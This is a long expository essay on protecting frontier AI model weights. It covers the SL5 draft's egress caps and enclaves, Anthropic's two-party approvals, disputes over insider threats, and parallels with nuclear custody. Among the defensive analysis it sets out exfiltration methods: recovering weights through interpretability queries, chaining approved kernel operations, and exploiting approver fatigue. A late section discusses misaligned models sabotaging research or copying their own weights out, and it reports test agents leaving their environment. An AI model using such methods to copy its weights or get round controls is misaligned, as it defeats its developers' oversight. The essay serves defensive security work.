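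The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a hardware-enforced cap on the outbound data rate of the isolated Weight Enclaves where the model runs. The limits Anthropic described in 2025 relied on the theft being detected before it finished. The SL5 cap has to work even if nobody notices the theft, so it must be low enough that stealing the weights would take longer than the developer needs to keep them secret.

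The formula can be turned round to find the rate this would require. To make a one-terabyte model take two years to remove, the cap would be

10¹² bytes ÷ (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 16,000 bytes per second,

or about 8,000 tokens per second at two bytes each. If a model writes 50 tokens per second for each user, that is enough for 160 people at once. A research group could work within this cap, but a public service could not. A cautious developer would use the compressed size instead. Allowing for 100-fold compression, the cap falls to about 80 tokens per second, which isn't enough for two users. The draft gives no figures of its own. Each organization would set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft's appendix lists the right thresholds as an open question.

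The draft states that the cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. This is more plausible for the draft's main case, a developer close to automating its own AI research, than for a chatbot, because such a developer would get more value from using the model internally than from selling access to it. The assumption fails for a company with a popular public product. The draft requires "alternative controls" in such cases but does not specify them, so it is not much help to that company.

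The draft also suggests ways for developers to keep the assumption true. They can put systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary, so that the data never crosses it. They can also process outputs before releasing them. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens of working for a 500-token answer, and sending only the answer would cut the traffic by about 95%. A developer could combine many experimental results into a summary, or have the strongest model send out only a plan, which a less capable model outside the boundary would carry out. These measures reduce legitimate traffic, so the developer can set a lower cap.

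Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media in locked briefcases. That would be manageable for an occasional new model, but it is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. The sites have to exchange gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. A full set of gradients has about as many numbers as the model itself, so a cap that holds back the weights also holds back the gradients. According to the draft, couriers could carry these updates between sites once a day, though this is speculative, and training across distant sites may turn out to be infeasible under the cap.

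### Muffett, Brundage and the value of size

Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, thinks protecting weights is a waste of effort. His response to RAND's report, *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, recalls three earlier attempts to control things that people could copy: the Unix operating system's source code, cryptography, and music and films. He considers Unix the closest comparison. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms. People largely ignored the terms and copied and hoarded the code, and Muffett thinks he still has some of the printouts. By about 1995 Linux had become a credible free replacement, and Unix became a commodity.

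Muffett expects the same to happen with AI. He notes that less than two years after the LLaMA leak, people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs for fun. He doesn't object to RAND's recommendations as ordinary security practice, and says he might apply them to a company's personnel database. But he believes a developer competes better by giving its work away and staying ahead of its rivals.

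In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agrees with pessimists that states have enormous resources and need to succeed only once, and that no company could tolerate security that halved the speed of its research. He also would not try to protect most algorithmic secrets.

He considers weights a much better target because they are very large and almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to them, including most researchers at the company that made it. (He says writing out a trillion parameters at one per second would take hundreds of thousands of years. The correct figure is about 32,000 years, which still supports his point.) A developer can therefore put "speed limits" on the cables out of a data center. It could also allow only certain kinds of query and response, up to a daily volume, and carefully review anything else.

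Brundage also answers the objection that a rival can distill the model from its answers instead of stealing the weights. In early 2025, he argued that the effect of distillation was sometimes overstated and that some attackers would still want the actual weights. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report supports his second point. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as the company makes distillation and other routes to the model's capabilities more expensive.

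His nuclear comparison is less convincing. He takes the fact that nobody has stolen a warhead and used it on a city as evidence that heavy investment in security can work. He anticipates the objection that warheads sit idle, and replies that planners also have to keep them available for use. But a missile can be available without anything leaving the site, whereas a public model has to send out answers all day. His other example, the private keys that underpin secure internet connections, is closer because billions of people depend on those keys without ever receiving them.

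Muffett's examples mostly involve information that its owner had to hand over. A researcher could not study the Unix source code without having it, and nobody can watch a whole film without receiving all of it. In the SL5 draft's terms, the required output was as large as the secret. The LLaMA leak fits this pattern, because Meta gave the files to everyone it approved. A company that serves a model over a network sends its customers only answers. In that case, the large size of the weights is a good reason to doubt that copyable information always escapes, provided the answers are small enough to allow a tight cap on outbound data. It is a weaker reason for a busy public service, which also has to detect stolen data hidden among its answers.

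Muffett also claims that secrecy loses its value once people have a free substitute, and the size of the weights is no argument against that. Linus Torvalds and other volunteers wrote the Linux kernel themselves, so no limit on AT&T's outbound data could have stopped them. But if Muffett is right that open models will catch up, a limit on outbound data only has to work until they do.

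## Two-party authorization and engineers' daily access at Anthropic

An egress limit slows down a thief who has already reached the weights. Anthropic controls who reaches them with two-party authorization, a software check that blocks an action until a second authorized person approves it. This resembles the nuclear two-person rule, but the military wrote that rule for work that happens rarely, and some engineers at an AI company may need the weights every day.

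### How an engineer gets access

Anthropic recommended two-party authorization nearly two years before it activated ASL-3. Its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* describes a system in which nobody has permanent access to the most critical computers. People ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic thought even a young AI company could.

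By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the process of authorizing access to its model weights. Under the system described in its ASL-3 report, any employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second party to authorize the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically, but Anthropic has not published how long it lasts, who may approve it, how many requests staff make or how many are refused.

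In February 2026, Anthropic specified that the second party is another employee and that the rule also covers "other sensitive resources". Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, but this doesn't involve a second person. Anthropic redacted the end of the passage on two-party control in both its February and April reports, citing public safety in the first and intellectual property in the second. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing text describes an exception, a weakness or only a technical detail.

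The rule has also not covered every route to the weights. Before Anthropic cut standing access, a change it reported in August, more people and programs than necessary could enter systems containing weights without requesting access each time. Entering such a system is not the same as opening the weights, but it would give an attacker a good starting point.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but lets it change the specific measures, so Anthropic could replace two-party authorization with something it considered equally robust. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its procedures, but this check would not test how well the security works.

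No outside assessment of two-party authorization itself appears to be public. Anthropic reported that outside auditors examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but did not describe them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report for its detailed *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But the review covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, not the risk that an employee might copy the model's weights.

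### What the second person sees

On a nuclear two-person team, a second qualified person stays for the whole job and can stop it at any point, whereas Anthropic's approver makes one decision before the work begins. If an engineer asks for access to debug a failed training run, the approver can check that the run failed and that the engineer works on it, but can't know what the engineer will type after getting access.

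An engineer who works alone with readable weights has an opportunity to tamper with them each time, even with approval. The Air Force counts each such opportunity as a violation. If Anthropic did the same, it might record violations throughout the day.

The software check is better suited to stopping a hacker who is using an honest engineer's account, which Anthropic gives as a main purpose of the control. Someone who has taken over an engineer's laptop still has to get past a second person, and the request may alert the engineer or the security team. Temporary access also leaves fewer open accounts to watch at any moment. These protections are useful because criminals often get into companies through employees' accounts. The check does much less against an engineer who has a plausible reason for access and intends to misuse it.

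Such an engineer would also benefit from choosing her own approver. Suppose that 1% of her 299 colleagues approve anything without reading it, and that each colleague's habits are independent of the others'. The chance that at least one of them is careless is

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%.

If an engineer knows which approver is the least careful and can choose that person, the check is only as strong as that approver. If the system picks an approver at random, her chance of getting a careless one falls to 1%. Anthropic's 2023 post describes people asking a coworker for approval, which suggests that the requester chooses, but the company has not said how the present system works.

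A developer could get closer to the nuclear rule by having the second person approve an action instead of a period of access. The engineer would write a program, a colleague would read it, and the computer would run exactly that version on the weights and return a limited amount of output. The colleague could spend an hour reviewing the program and test it on a harmless model first, whereas someone watching a technician's hands has only a moment to notice a mistake.

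Anthropic's code review already works roughly like two-party authorization. The ASL-3 report describes extra reviews for some changes, mandatory cryptographic signatures and designated teams responsible for critical parts of the code. These controls matter as much as the access request, because an engineer who could secretly change the software that loads the weights would not need permission to open them.

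Advance review doesn't work well for debugging, because each command depends on the result of the last one. The closest equivalent would be a shared session, in which a second engineer watches the commands live and can cut the connection. That would be a two-person rule, but every debugging session would need two engineers instead of one.

### Jobs that need the weights

In their RAND report, Nevo and colleagues advise developers to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and harden the interfaces for using the model. This is probably better advice than adding approvals, because most people who work on a model need the results of running it and have no use for the weights file.

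| Job | What the software does with the weights | What the person usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reads and rewrites all of them | Measurements of progress, and control of settings and data |
| Debugging | Reads the part that has failed | Error reports, and sometimes the raw numbers |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts some or all of them | A way to submit examples and test the result |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Runs the model and records its internal activity | The recordings, and sometimes the weights |
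| Safety testing | Runs the model, perhaps without its usual filters | Answers to test questions |
| Product development | Runs the model | Answers to ordinary requests |

The February Risk Report lists models that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned, the most capable of which is based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Those customers presumably submitted their examples through a service and never received the weights. Most employees could also work through a service, even for fine-tuning.

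Interpretability is harder to move behind an interface. Researchers often want a measurement that nobody has thought of before, so a fixed menu of functions would hold them back. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". How well this works depends on what the tools allow. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

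*y* = *Wx*.

If a tool lets a researcher set *x* and read *y*, she can set the first input to 1 and all the others to 0, and the output will be the first column of *W*. Repeating this for each input gives her all of *W*, so 10,000 queries would reveal every weight in a layer with 10,000 inputs. Researchers have good reason to set a layer's inputs, since this lets them test what the layer does, so a safe tool would have to limit how many such queries a person can make or how precise the answers are. RAND's advice to harden interfaces therefore has to go together with its advice to reduce access.

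Keeping copies of the weights on only a few systems is easier for research than for serving customers. Anthropic's largest models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own service, and a company can't centralize those copies without losing some customers. It could still keep every copy that researchers use in one place.

### 600 approvals a day

The effect of reducing access is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 300 engineers make two requests a day each:

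300 engineers × 2 requests = 600 approvals a day.

If each approval lasted four hours, two requests would cover an eight-hour day. Limiting each approval to one hour would give an intruder less time to use a stolen session, but it would require 2,400 approvals.

If an approver spends two minutes on each request, 600 requests a day take 20 hours of work. Dividing that work among the 300 engineers would take only four minutes of each engineer's day, but the approvers would then be the requesters' own teammates, who have the most reason to be helpful. Five security specialists would be more independent, but each would have 120 requests a day, or one every four minutes.

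Boredom may be a bigger problem than workload. Over 250 working days, the company would process

600 × 250 = 150,000 requests a year.

If one of these 150,000 requests is malicious, an approver who accepts everything makes the right decision 149,999 times. Conscientious approvers who wrongly questioned 1% of the honest requests would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each real one. Colleagues would soon resent the questions, and the approvers would have little evidence that asking helped.

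Hospitals have long had this problem. Their software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and research reviews have found that doctors override from about half to more than 90% of these warnings. Many of the overrides are correct, because many of the warnings don't matter for the particular patient. But doctors who learn this can also dismiss a warning that does matter.

Attackers can also tire people deliberately. In 2022, a hacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The case is only partly comparable to two-party authorization, because the contractor was approving a login to his own account, not a colleague's request.

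According to Anthropic, it had a related problem with its own reviewers in spring 2026, when staff were producing training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, faster than its checking system could handle. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for human review, but reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for repair. It has not published comparable figures for weight access, so outsiders don't know how carefully its approvers review requests.

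Better research tools would help by reducing the number of engineers who need direct access. If only 30 still needed it, twice a week each, the company would have 60 requests a week, or 12 per working day. One specialist could read them properly, ask for evidence and join some of the sessions. To measure how often approvers notice bad requests, the company could also send them occasional fake ones that they should refuse, as airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

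### Separating knowledge from access

A second person is less useful if the first knows how to defeat the protections without being noticed. The military therefore bars people from two-person teams if they know Sigma 14 secrets, which are the ways to bypass a weapon's protections. A spy would then have to recruit both someone who knows the weakness and someone else who can reach the weapon.

The military can maintain this separation because weapon designers and maintenance crews already work in different organizations. A technician can follow a certified procedure for years without knowing how to bypass the lock, but an engineer repairing an access system has to know what is wrong with it.

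Anthropic removes some details of its current protections from the public Frontier Safety Roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the unredacted version to all full-time employees. Some of them can presumably also request access to the weights.

Until July 2026, Anthropic shared complete Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Under its new policy, at least 200 employees receive the complete version, and regular-clearance staff receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The policy reduces the number of people who know the most sensitive details, but Anthropic has not said whether any of the employees who receive the complete version may also have access to the weights.

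A good argument for circulating the full report widely is that employees who have read it can object if the public version hides something important. A developer that copied the Sigma 14 rule completely would lose some of those critics or have to take away their access to the weights.

A partial separation seems practical. Staff who look for weaknesses could attack a system holding a file of random numbers the same size as the model. They would learn whether a theft was possible without having access to the real weights. Anyone who knew of an unrepaired flaw in the access system could lose the right to open the weights or approve requests until someone fixed it. This restriction would usually be short because software flaws often take days or weeks to fix, whereas a weakness in a warhead may last as long as the weapon. But a company with only a few engineers who understand the system would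 struggle to find enough people for both roles.

### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic's security standard does not cover threats from the people who can use its two-party system. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the company changed the ASL-3 standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders". Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term includes any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. In nuclear custody, officials screen people with this kind of access most closely.

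The changelog in Anthropic's policy explains that the company's main concern at this level was that large numbers of people might use an unprotected model to help make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its restrictions, than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the model.

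The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the number of employees is weak evidence. If one person posted the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA, everybody would have an unprotected model. The risk depends on how likely any employee is to do this, and Anthropic has not published an estimate.

A second dispute followed in November 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in offering Claude on its cloud. An outside critic argued that Anthropic was violating its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, because the weights were running in these three companies' data centers. He said that if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He pointed to Anthropic's own work on confidential computing as a sign that ordinary data centers could not withstand such a theft.

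The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%. He did not consider Anthropic's choice of hosts reckless, but he objected that the policy promised something the company probably could not deliver.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception wherever its models ran, including in the cloud. He would not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee first answered that the May change had put this threat out of scope, because "insider" can include people at partner companies. The critic objected that nearly everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He thought the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people under the broader reading, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

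The employee then clarified that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorized access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Data center workers who could touch the machines but lacked that authorization were therefore still in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

The remaining disagreement was about hardware. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that standing next to a server doesn't let anyone read its data, and that Amazon has designed its system so that even its most privileged staff can't get in. An outside security firm had examined that design and found no gaps. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of breaking into it. Both points can be true, since a design that stops an administrator from logging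 in may not stop a laboratory team that has taken the server apart. The critic's case is strongest when the attacker is that kind of team, but the team would need considerable help to remove servers without anyone noticing.

The employee had said he would push for clearer wording, but in February 2026 Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems and listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against. A cloud technician could fall under either category. According to rud.is, the August Risk Report also excludes sophisticated insiders, and it warns that the number of places to attack is growing as Anthropic adds computers at providers with uneven security.

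Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for models that can automate AI research. Developers would have to protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to meeting it alone. In October 2026 Anthropic also added goals for physical security because it is building its own data centers. The people who can touch the machines there will work for Anthropic or its contractors, so there should be less argument about whether they are insiders.

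## The SL5 draft standard and automated access to weights

Engineers account for only a small part of the access to a model's weights. Software reads and writes them on a schedule or in response to demand, without anyone filing a request. Nuclear custody rules offer little guidance here because a warhead stays where it is until people move it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts to set custody rules for weights that software handles unattended.

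### Jobs that run without anyone asking

Several kinds of automatic job need the weights:

- Saving checkpoints. During training, software regularly saves the current weights so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint usually includes other data that the training program needs, which can make it several times as large as the weights alone.
- Restarting. After a failure, software loads the latest checkpoint and training continues from there.
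- Updating practice copies. In reinforcement learning, some accelerators run the model on practice tasks while others adjust the weights according to the results. Software has to keep sending the new weights to the accelerators doing the tasks.
- Evaluation. Software loads a checkpoint and tests it to show whether training is going well.
- Compression for serving. Software often quantizes the finished weights, which creates another complete copy in a smaller format.
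- Starting replicas. When demand rises or a server fails, software loads the weights onto more accelerators.

Failures alone cause some of these jobs to run often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during a 54-day period of training its largest Llama 3 model.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every half hour (48 a day), runs 20 tests on each one, updates its practice copies every five minutes (288 a day) and starts 1,000 replicas a day. If each test loads the weights afresh, the total is

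48 + (48 × 20) + 288 + 1,000 = 2,296 operations a day.

If each approval took two minutes, approving them all would take about 77 hours of work a day. If training also had to pause while someone approved each checkpoint, thousands of expensive accelerators would sit idle for 96 minutes a day. These numbers are invented, but a large developer could easily exceed them.

A bigger problem is that the approver would have no basis for judging an automated request. When an engineer gives a reason for needing the weights, a colleague can question it. A checkpoint job runs every half hour on a schedule, and its request would look the same if an intruder had changed the program to also send a copy somewhere else. The approver would need to know what the program does, and people can find that out before it runs.

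### The Task Force behind the draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American policy organization. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said it had around 40 people. By March 2026, when it published version 0.1 of its standard, it had about 100 people on its technical side alone. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

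The draft's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency. Engineers who run AI systems therefore had a chance to object to unworkable rules. But the Task Force cautions that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the draft doesn't bind their employers.

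The Task Force wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It therefore started with whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The online edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls, each of which adds to an entry in NIST's catalog of security controls. Most ordinary security measures will come in later versions.

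The target date also reflects what the Task Force expects AI to be doing by then. It cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028. At a company where AI does much of the research, even more of the work on weights would be automated.

According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the Task Force is now building prototypes of SL5 data centers in coordination with leading developers. The prototypes should test the draft better than further discussion would, because nobody has yet shown that a company can train a large model under the draft's rules.

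### Inside a Weight Enclave

The draft describes the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside world. It contains Weight Enclaves, which house the systems with direct access to protected models, including those for training, serving, fine-tuning and interpretability. A Weight Enclave is much bigger than the enclave in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, which was a walled-off part of a single computer. The Task Force hasn't decided whether each Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, but none may span more than one site.

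Only programs on an approved list may run in a Weight Enclave. Before adding a program, the developer has to test it and sign it cryptographically. The developer signs a program by computing its hash and combining the hash with a private key. Any machine with the matching public key can then check that nobody has changed the program. The accelerators themselves must check signatures, including those on the small programs that carry out individual steps of the model's arithmetic.

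The Task Force also bans interactive coding in these enclaves, so an engineer can't open a session, type a command, look at some weights and decide what to try next. This removes the opportunity that Anthropic's access system still gives an approved engineer, but it makes debugging much slower. If writing, testing and signing each diagnostic program took half a day, a fault that needed ten of them would take a working week to find.

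Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network. A developer has to move the weights, and anything else too large for the outbound data cap, on encrypted physical media. Nuclear-style custody is sensible for moving a model between buildings, which happens rarely enough to use couriers, receipts and a second person. The thousands of daily reads stay inside one building.

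Experiments that AI models design and run happen outside the enclaves. If a protected model proposes a new training method, for example, the model runs in a Weight Enclave, but the code it writes runs elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in a confined environment with few privileges. The code can run before people have fully reviewed it, so research doesn't have to wait for them. It can't read the protected weights, because they aren't in that environment.

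This works well when the experiment uses a small model. It is much less convenient when the experiment has to change the protected model, for example by training it on new data, because people have to review and sign code that needs the weights. Arguably, a good reason to have this rule is that it would hinder a company that wanted AI to improve its strongest model without human involvement.

### A signature in place of a witness

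The nuclear two-person rule applies at the moment someone touches the weapon. In a Weight Enclave, people make their judgment earlier:

1. An engineer writes a program that will use the weights.
2. Other people review and test it.
3. Someone signs the approved version.
4. Machines check the signature and run the program as often as they need to.

This is a much better use of human attention than approving each run. At 48 checkpoints a day, a 90-day training run produces 4,320 of them. If reviewers spend 20 hours on the checkpoint program, that comes to

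72,000 seconds ÷ 4,320 ≈ 17 seconds per checkpoint.

Approving each checkpoint for two minutes would take 144 hours, and the approvers would learn nothing about the program.

The signature is more like a tamper seal than a second person. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) provides for seals on certain components, so that people can detect tampering without having watched the component continuously. A signature likewise shows that nobody has changed a program since its approval, but not that the reviewers were right to approve it. A technician's mistake affects one weapon, and a colleague may catch it in time, whereas a flaw that the reviewers miss runs unobserved thousands of times, on every machine that uses the program.

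Whoever controls the signing key can also approve any program. The draft refers to NIST's general control on managing keys, but it adds no rule about who may sign or how many people must review a program. This omission is surprising because so much depends on the signature. A developer could fill this gap by splitting the signing key among several people. Unlike the keys that decrypt weights for serving, a signing key is needed only when a program changes, so waiting for its holders would be tolerable.

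The Task Force expects developers to use language models to review code, and warns that attackers could write code designed to deceive those models. Two-person control requires someone who can recognize a wrong act, but if a model writes a program and a copy of the same model reviews it, whatever misled the first may well mislead the second.

### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

Nuclear custody also involves approving software in advance, because the certification that the Department of Defense requires before nuclear operations covers software. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets rules for the programs themselves, and some are stricter than the SL5 draft.

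The Air Force and the SL5 draft have different rules about who checks software. When the Air Force's safety office requires independent verification, the program manager must appoint an organization separate from the one that wrote the software, and the safety office must agree that the two are independent. The SL5 draft requires testing before software enters an enclave, but it doesn't require anyone outside the developer to do the testing.

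The Air Force also defines software to include scripts, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does. A similar definition would be a useful addition to the SL5 draft, whose signing rule covers code but doesn't mention configuration. If a checkpoint program saves the weights to an address listed in a settings file, an intruder could redirect the weights by editing one line of that file, and the program's signature would remain valid.

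Certification can also lapse when the hardware or supporting software changes. The Department of the Air Force accepts software that the National Security Agency has already certified for its own equipment, provided the processor design, clock rate, operating system, compiler and other conditions are identical. Under the same rule, an AI developer would need a new certification whenever it bought a new generation of accelerators, even if its code stayed the same.

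The military makes some allowance for software that changes often. A 2022 revision of the manual added an attachment on acceptable uses of continuous delivery, the practice of releasing small updates frequently. The contrast between an unchanging weapon and a company's daily code changes is therefore less sharp than it was.

A harder difference to resolve is that certified nuclear software still has to wait for an order, however many times it has run correctly, so a person makes a decision at the moment that matters most. Work in a Weight Enclave has no such moment, because software loads and copies weights all day and a theft is another copy, sent to the wrong place.

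### Permitted operations in harmful combinations

An attacker can misuse approved programs even if every one has been thoroughly reviewed. An accelerator runs a long series of small operations, and the host computer selects which to run next. Signature checks stop an attacker who controls the host from adding new operations, but he can still choose the order of the approved ones and the data they work on.

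Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory, another converts numbers into a different format, and a third places results where the service collects its answers. Running the model requires all three. If an attacker runs them in that order on a block of weights, the service sends out part of the model as if it were an answer. Reviewers who examined each operation separately would have no reason to reject any of them.

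They can't examine every combination either. With 200 approved operations, the number of possible ten-step sequences is

200¹⁰ ≈ 10²³.

Most of these sequences would be useless to a thief, but nobody can read through them to find the few that aren't.

The Task Force suggests two approaches. In the first, the accelerator accepts only an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. This resembles the written procedure that a nuclear maintenance team follows, where doing a permitted step at the wrong time is a violation. This approach should suit repetitive work, such as serving a finished model, but researchers who keep changing how a model trains would keep needing approval for new sequences.

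The other approach joins many small operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, which the developer verifies as a whole. The host then has fewer pieces to rearrange. A developer could do this without waiting for chipmakers to redesign their chips, but its engineers would have to write and check more complicated code. They would still have to verify that the larger programs can't leak data when someone combines them.

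Neither approach has yet proved practical for all the work the enclaves have to support. Until one does, the cap on outbound data has to limit the damage from any harmful combination the reviewers miss.

### Guarded rooms and weight custodians

The Task Force keeps the two-person rule in its original form for physical access. All SL5 Network hardware must be in Red Zones, which are rooms built to the construction standards of US intelligence agencies. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff in the highest of five screening tiers may enter without an escort, and one of them must stay with anyone else throughout the visit.

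The nuclear rule transfers well here because the work is similar. Someone replacing a server part does it by hand, and a colleague beside him can see if he attaches something that doesn't belong. But the rule would apply in many rooms, because every place from which staff can reach the SL5 Network also counts as a Red Zone, including an office in San Francisco if the company has one there. Read literally, the draft would require an escort for every researcher in that office who isn't in the top tier. The company would have to employ many escorts or put far more people in that tier than the word "custodian" suggests.

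The draft requires two-party authorization, which it calls dual authorization, for certain actions on a computer. Each organization chooses which actions need it, paying particular attention to those involving protected models or their keys. At least one of the two people must be a weight custodian from the top tier. This is stricter than the rule Anthropic has described, and it would narrow an engineer's choice of approver. NIST's accompanying guidance suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

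The custodian requirement applies to "weight operations", which the Task Force doesn't define. If the term included every checkpoint and new replica, the rule would be impossible to follow. The rule is more useful for unusual acts, such as exporting a model, decrypting a backup or changing the list of approved programs.

The five tiers run from SenL-1 to SenL-5, short for "sensitivity level". Staff accept more obligations as their access increases:

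| Tier | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal record checks |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, dual authorization duties |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

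Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern. The draft keeps the nuclear principle of continuous screening but doesn't mention the medical evaluations and drug tests that the military requires.

### Doubts about private vetting

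The Task Force doubts that a private company can screen people well enough for SL5. A state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts could recruit an employee or prepare someone to apply for a job. A company can interview references and search the records it can legally access, but it can't check a government's intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign officer.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an undated web page that words the rule differently, describes vetting at the highest tiers as still "an active area of research". It describes two options. The government could investigate and approve staff itself, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. Or companies could use the five tiers on their own, preferably with information from the government.

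Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that developers employ too many foreign technical staff in important positions to rely on US citizens alone. She also thought that the strict separation of information typical of government programs would reduce productivity too much. The Task Force still has to work out equivalent checks for foreign staff, and isn't sure how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. California law matters most because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

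Who checks the company is also unsettled. Under the draft, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether its Red Zones meet the standard. The Task Force asks whether this means much compared with government accreditation. A security officer whose employer has already paid for the building has an obvious reason to approve it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues more broadly that Washington should treat the security of leading AI developers as its own responsibility. Its case is strong at least on vetting, because the missing powers belong to the government.

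### Training in more than one building

The Task Force's doubts about training one model at several sites come from the daily courier exchange that the data cap might require. Accelerators normally combine their results after every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, there are

86,400 seconds ÷ 10 = 8,640 steps a day.

With one delivery a day, each site would complete 8,640 steps before receiving the other sites' results. Researchers have trained models with hundreds of steps between exchanges, so infrequent exchanges might work, but this gap would be much longer. A developer might instead have to build one very large data center and find enough electricity for it in one place.

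A network link would avoid the delay if anyone could make it safe enough. For ordinary connections between SL5 sites, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This applies the nuclear principle of independent layers fairly directly. The Task Force doesn't know whether even several such devices would protect a long-distance link from the most capable states.

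### AI models as insiders

Unlike a warhead, an AI model might help someone steal it, and the Task Force counts models among the possible insiders. A model that has goals its developer didn't intend, or that an attacker has compromised, might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment.

The first version has no measures specific to misaligned models. The Task Force expects defenses against foreign states to cover much of the same ground, and plans to address the threat more directly in later versions. That expectation is largely right. Neither a spy nor an agent running experiments outside a Weight Enclave can get unsigned code to run inside it. The cap on outbound data applies regardless of who or what sends it. The draft also requires shielded racks around protected models, partly because an advanced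 model might be able to send messages through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

The personnel rules, such as interviewing references and reporting foreign travel, have no obvious equivalent for a model. An attacker can influence a model without interacting with it directly, by planting harmful material in its training data or in the documents it reads. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in an isolated area while software screens it. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. The Task Force concedes that even the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker.

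A model also needs no permission to enter a Weight Enclave, since its weights are already there. Its answers must leave the enclave to be used, and some may be programs that the developer later signs and runs inside it. The developer could require review of these programs by people who did not rely on the model's advice, and could bar AI agents from holding signing keys. The draft requires neither, and both would become harder to maintain as models wrote more of the code.

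## RAND's design for a sealed inference data center

The SL5 draft has to allow for training and research, which keep changing both the weights and the programs that use them. A site that only answers requests with a finished model is a much simpler case. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind. If nuclear custody rules suit model weights anywhere, they should suit them here, because the design gives up most of the flexibility that caused problems in the earlier cases.

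### Starting from the losses

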